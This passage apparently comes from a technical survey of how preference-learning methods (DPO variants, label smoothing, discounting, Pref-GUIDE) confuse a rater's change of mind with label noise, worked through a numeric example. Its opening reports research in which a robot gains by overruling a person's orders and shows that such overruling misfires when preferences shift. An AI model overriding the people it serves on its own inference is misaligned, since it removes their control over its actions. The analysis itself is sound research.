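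Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend the question to a series of orders. The robot learns a person's preferences from her orders and follows an order only if it matches what the robot infers she wants. They prove that the best such robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by overruling her, though it learns more slowly from her orders.

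Their proofs assume that preferences never change. Suppose a person gives the running example's 800 early orders, mostly for A, and then changes her mind. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate keeps choosing A until most of her orders are for B, which takes about 800 more orders. Until then, it overrules 88% of her new orders, the ones that express her current preference.

A better estimate of β wouldn't prevent this. Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood robot behaves the same regardless of the β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate of the reward. The behavior of a robot that averages over its full posterior does depend on β, because β determines how much weight the robot gives the orders relative to its prior beliefs.

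Milli and colleagues also found that a robot disobeys too often if its model lacks a feature the person cares about, and that it can then do worse than a robot that obeys every order. The date is such a feature for a person who has changed her mind. Their check for missing features has the robot obey a first batch of orders while testing whether it could explain each one on its own. This check would miss a change of mind, because each order makes sense on its own and the orders conflict only when taken together.

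In the running example, the rater now prefers B by 2, but the pooled model puts A ahead by 0.99 with almost no uncertainty and represents her as a steady, noisy rater. A system using that model would calculate that asking her before giving the long answer loses 0.27 on average, because she would wrongly refuse it 27% of the time. In fact, she would correctly refuse it 88% of the time, so asking would reduce her average loss from 2 to 0.24, a gain of 1.76.

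A system unsure which description is right should therefore ask her when it gives the reversal a probability above about 13%, where 1.76 × 0.13 roughly equals 0.27 × 0.87. This threshold depends on the size of the preference and does not include the burden of interrupting her. Chatbot developers mostly fix β at 1, so the calculation applies most directly to systems that estimate a person's reliability and act on it. When such a system estimates a low β, it has reason to repeat some old questions before giving her answers less weight.

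## What happens when drift is corrected as if it were noise

A developer who assumes that conflicting labels are careless will usually try to clean them up. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could cut a language model's win rate by 30%. The usual remedies assume that the rater has one fixed preference and sometimes mislabels it. But the rater in the running example has had two preferences, first a margin of +2 for the long answer and then a margin of −2.

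### Undoing an assumed flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same chance e, below one half, of ending up the wrong way round. For each comparison they take the ordinary loss L on the recorded label and the loss L′ on the same label reversed, and train on

[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

This loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on the clean labels. The derivation is for DPO, but it also applies to reward models.

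On a single pair, let q be the share of labels for A. Each A label adds (1 − e) times the loss for predicting A, and each B label subtracts e times that loss. The total weight on predicting A is therefore [q(1 − e) − (1 − q)e]/(1 − 2e), which simplifies to

(q − e)/(1 − 2e)

In the running example, A won 73% of the labels (q = 0.73). Correcting for a flip rate e of 0.2 makes the fit behave as if A had won 88%, which corresponds to log-odds of +2. This is exactly the preference she abandoned, because a complete reversal and a matching rate of random flips produce the same win rates. With λ at 0.5, the trained model would give her the short answer 2% of the time, instead of 12% without the correction.

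Chowdhury and colleagues treat the error rate e as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. If a rater reversed her preferences on many pairs, and 20% of her labels came after the reversal, the value of e that best predicted a random held-out set would be 0.2. The developer would then mistake the share of labels that came after the reversal for her error rate.

Correcting drift as if it were noise restores whichever preference supplied more labels. If a rater changed her mind after the first 20% of her labels, the correction would give the developer her current preference at full strength, which is a better result than pooling her old and new labels.

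The corrected margin is also less certain. Chowdhury and colleagues find that their method needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO on clean data, or 2.8 times as many when e is 0.2 and 25 times when e is 0.4. With 1,000 labels, the margin of +2 has a standard error of 0.22, but her current margin of −2 is still 18 standard errors away.

In their main experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward for a positive tone. They reversed a random 40% of 10,000 training labels. After 1,000 steps, reviews from ordinary DPO scored 0.88 on average, while those from the corrected version scored 0.99, as high as DPO trained on clean labels. If the labeler had instead wanted positive reviews for the first 60% of the labels and negative ones for the rest, the training data would look the same without dates, and a model trained with the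 corrected method would still write positive reviews almost every time.

**Label smoothing** adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, so the developer trains on (1 − e)L + eL′. Chowdhury and colleagues trace this method, which practitioners call conservative DPO, to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. A's share becomes e + (1 − 2e)q. In the running example, an e of 0.2 makes that share 0.64 and lowers the margin from 0.99 to 0.56. The trained model would give the short answer 24% of the time, so smoothing harms this rater less than the other noise remedies do. But it would also cut a steady rater's true margin from 2 to 0.99, the same reduction that drift caused.

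### A flip rate for every pair

Most changes of mind affect only some pairs, and applying a single flip rate to every pair distorts those on which nothing changed. Suppose the rater has always preferred one answer to another by a reward margin of 1.5, so that it wins 82% of their comparisons. Correcting that share for a flip rate e of 0.2 gives 1.03, which is not a probability, and the loss keeps falling as the fitted margin grows without limit.

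Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. In their model, the person first chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and then something outside her judgement, such as a distraction, may reverse the label. A logistic regression predicts the flip probability from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are under the language model, and their reward margin. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. If the flip probability for a pair exceeds one half, the method trains on the reversed label.

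If a rater changes her mind only about length, her labels conflict on pairs that differ in length. The regression can use length, so it can assign those pairs a high flip rate without raising the rate for others. This avoids the runaway margins, but it restores her old preference for length more precisely than a uniform correction would.

Adding the date to the regression wouldn't help. In the running example, a true preference of +2 would fit the labels perfectly if the flip rate were zero before the reversal and 100% after it. The method would then flip every recent label to support the preference she gave up. A true preference of −2 would fit equally well if all the early labels were flipped instead. Xu and colleagues start the flip regression from what the language model has learned early in training, reasoning that networks learn general patterns before they fit noise. Here the general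 pattern is the old preference, so the procedure would probably settle on that.

Their tests count this behaviour as success. They scored each training pair with a function of its features, reversed the labels on the highest-scoring pairs, and measured accuracy on unaltered test labels. With 40% of the training labels reversed, a one-billion-parameter model trained with their method on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, picked the right response 70.8% of the time. Ordinary DPO reached 51.9%, Chowdhury and colleagues' correction 47.7%, and the best competing method 54.1%. This is a large improvement if the reversed labels are errors, but if the rater meant them, the method has overruled her on 40% of the pairs.

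### Votes, filters and reliability weights

**Majority voting.** Suppose the developer collects five labels on each pair, at random dates through the year, and keeps only the majority choice. The long answer wins 73% of single labels but 87% of majority votes, for a margin of 1.92, which almost completely restores the old preference. If all five labels came on the same day, the margin would be 1.33, because majority votes after the reversal would go to the short answer.

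**Filtering by loss.** Some methods treat labels with high loss under the model as probable errors and drop them or give them less weight. The pooled model predicts the long answer, so every label for the short one has high loss. In a set of 1,000 labels, dropping every label for the short answer would remove about 95 of the 800 from before the reversal and 176 of the 200 from after it. Only labels for the long answer would remain, so the margin would have no upper limit.

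**Dropping inconsistent raters.** Suppose 100 raters all prefer the long answer by 2 log-odds at first, and 40 of them reverse that preference after 80% of their labels. If the developer repeats questions at random dates, the 60 steady raters give the same answer 79% of the time, and the other 40 do so only 60% of the time. Dropping raters who score below 70% would remove everyone who changed their mind.

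| Labels used | Margin for the long answer |
|---|---|
| All 100 raters, whole year | +1.52 |
| Only the raters who pass the consistency check | +2.00 |
| All 100 raters, after the reversal | +0.31 |

The screen moves the reward away from what the group now wants. If the questions had been repeated on the same day, the screen would have kept all 100 raters, since both sets give the same answer 79% of the time when asked again after a short interval.

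A model can weight raters by reliability by fitting one shared reward and a separate β for each rater. It would fit these pooled labels perfectly with a margin of 2, a β of 1 for the steady raters and a β of 0.49 for the 40 whose preferences changed. Although this model uses everyone's labels, its shared margin is the same as if the developer had discarded the labels from those 40.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

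Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that methods with a fixed reward treat changed preferences as label noise, and that the reward should instead depend on time. Their non-stationary DPO multiplies the loss on each comparison by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the label's time step, T is the present and γ is below 1. The newest labels have a weight of 1, and the method becomes ordinary DPO as γ approaches 1.

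Suppose the running example's labels are spread evenly over 100 time steps. The last 20 steps, after the reversal, supply 20% of the labels.

| Discount γ | Share of the weight after the reversal | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 20% | +0.99 |
| 0.95 | 65% | −0.45 |
| 0.9 | 88% | −1.31 |
| 0.8 | 99% | −1.92 |

With a γ of 0.95, the new preference would take about 14 time steps to outweigh the old one, so the long answer would still be ahead if the preference had changed within the last ten.

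Son and colleagues give the formula γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of reward weights and B is an upper limit on how far those weights have moved in total. Developers seldom know B, but γ does not need to be exact. In a synthetic test with eight weights, the reward direction rotated 90 degrees during the middle third of 100 time steps, much like the rater who moved from background to tone. The formula gives a γ of about 0.94 there, and accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Fitting only a recent window of labels worked equally well if the window covered just the final third. A longer window included the older, conflicting labels, and a window of ten steps slowed training.

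The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on three datasets with artificial drift:

- Survey answers that moved gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting predicted the final country's preferences more than 60% of the time, against about 55% for ordinary DPO.
- Comparisons from UltraFeedback, labelled by one reward model up to a change point and by another from then on. The change came at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100, and the two models disagreed on between 50% and 100% of the 10,000 training pairs.
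- Comparisons from Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data, labelled first for helpfulness and later for safety.

The advantage over ordinary DPO reached 20 percentage points on the second and third datasets and was largest when the change was recent and the two sets of preferences disagreed most. When 70% or fewer of the pairs changed, the two methods did about equally well. Adding the time step to the prompt and training as usual barely helped on the survey data.

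In these experiments, reward models or survey percentages supplied the labels and the researchers assigned the dates, so the data doesn't record any person changing their mind. For the third dataset, the researchers also computed γ from the change point, which a developer with real labels would first have to find.

### Comparing feedback only within short windows

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses recordings of 50 people who each scored a game-playing agent while it learned. They gave running scores between −1 and 1 for five minutes of a bowling game and ten minutes each of a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. The same behaviour often got very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen think that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to reach the goal.

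The method compares every pair among ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, giving 45 comparisons per window. Two scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one person's comparisons then serves as the reward once that person has left.

Comparing scores within a window works because a change in someone's general standard cancels out. Suppose a person gives 0.6 to exploring and 0.8 to heading for the treasure at first, but 0.1 and 0.3 a few minutes later. A model that predicts the scores would have to fit an early score for exploring that is higher than the later score for heading for the treasure, even though heading for the treasure scores higher within each window.

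They would change nothing in the running example. Its labels are already comparisons, each made in a single moment, so the windows before the reversal favour the long answer and those after it favour the short one. Pooling them gives 0.99 again. Pref-GUIDE corrects for drift in how strictly a person rates, but the final fit still needs dates to account for a change in which response she prefers.

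Removing the window noticeably worsened the trained agents. This is better evidence of drift than the inconsistent scores, which random scoring would also produce. If the scores contained only random error, comparing two from opposite ends of a session would be as reliable as comparing two given close together.

With the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the method beat a model fitted directly to the scores in all three games. With all 50, it fell slightly behind in the treasure hunt. In Ji and Chen's strongest version, the 50 personal reward models voted on each pair, and this beat a reward designed by experts in the two harder games. Labels recording the share of votes worked better than labels recording only the majority's choice. Vote shares preserve the small margins that majority voting inflates. However, Ji and Chen were measuring disagreement between people, and nobody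 has shown that vote shares do the same for one person's changing views.

### The wrong remedy in each direction

The table below compares the remedies on two histories that look the same when labels are undated. In one, a random 20% of labels were recorded backwards, and in the other, preferences reversed for the last 20% of labels.

| Remedy | Cause is noise | Cause is drift |
|---|---|---|
| *Margin the developer wants* | *+2* | *−2* |
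| None (pooling) | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| Flip correction, e = 0.2 | +2 | +2 |
| Label smoothing, e = 0.2 | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| Majority of five votes | +1.92 | +1.92 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | +0.99, less certain | −1.31 |
| Last 20% of labels only | +0.99, less certain | −2 |

The remedies that don't use dates give the same margin in both columns, so each can be right for at most one column. Of the remedies here, only discounting responds to drift, but it makes the estimate less accurate when there is no drift.

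With a γ of 0.9 and 1,000 labels, a discounted fit is only as precise as an ordinary fit to about 190 labels, and the standard error of the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.16. This loss of precision matters more on pairs with few labels. If the long answer's win rate is 0.73, ten labels fail to give it a majority 11% of the time, but the two newest labels alone fail to do so 47% of the time.

Son and colleagues found no such penalty in practice. On a version of UltraFeedback without drift, discounting matched ordinary DPO, and they conclude that it is safe to use when nobody knows whether preferences have changed. But that test had 10,000 comparisons, all labelled by one reward model. Their theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the one they cite for standard methods with a fixed reward. The upper limit they prove on the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the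 number of labels, compared with n^(−1/2) for the standard methods. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times as many.

An agent that overwrites its record of a person's tastes discounts the old evidence completely. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* tests agents that keep written notes on each simulated user and revise a note when the user corrects them. After the researchers swapped every user's preferences, agents that could only ask questions before acting rarely asked any, because their notes left nothing in doubt. In household tasks they did worse than an agent with no memory. Agents that accepted corrections after acting recovered quickly. However, the simulated users followed fixed profiles, and in the shopping tasks a rule-based judge gave the corrections. With a real person, one careless remark could cause the agent to overwrite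 a correct note.

### Changes a developer may want to ignore

The table's right-hand column assumes that the developer wants the rater's current preference. If she reversed only because she was exhausted, and would prefer the long answer by 2 again after a rest, the developer wants a margin of +2. Flip correction then gives the right margin from the same labels and dates, while discounting does not.

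Ji and Chen classify fatigue and lapses of attention as noise, and shifting expectations as drift. Keswani and colleagues draw a similar distinction between tired and settled views. A developer who discounts old labels has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to treat the latest preference as the one that matters.

Son and colleagues explicitly choose to prioritise present preferences, citing work by Micah Carroll and colleagues that describes several possible targets when preferences change. They note that a model trained this way stays fixed after release, so it will reflect preferences from later users' past. They also point out that a developer could centre the weights on another date and discount the labels on both sides of it. Weighting by date would still not suit a tired rater, because fatigue follows the hours since her last break more closely than the calendar, so the weights would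 have to follow those hours too.
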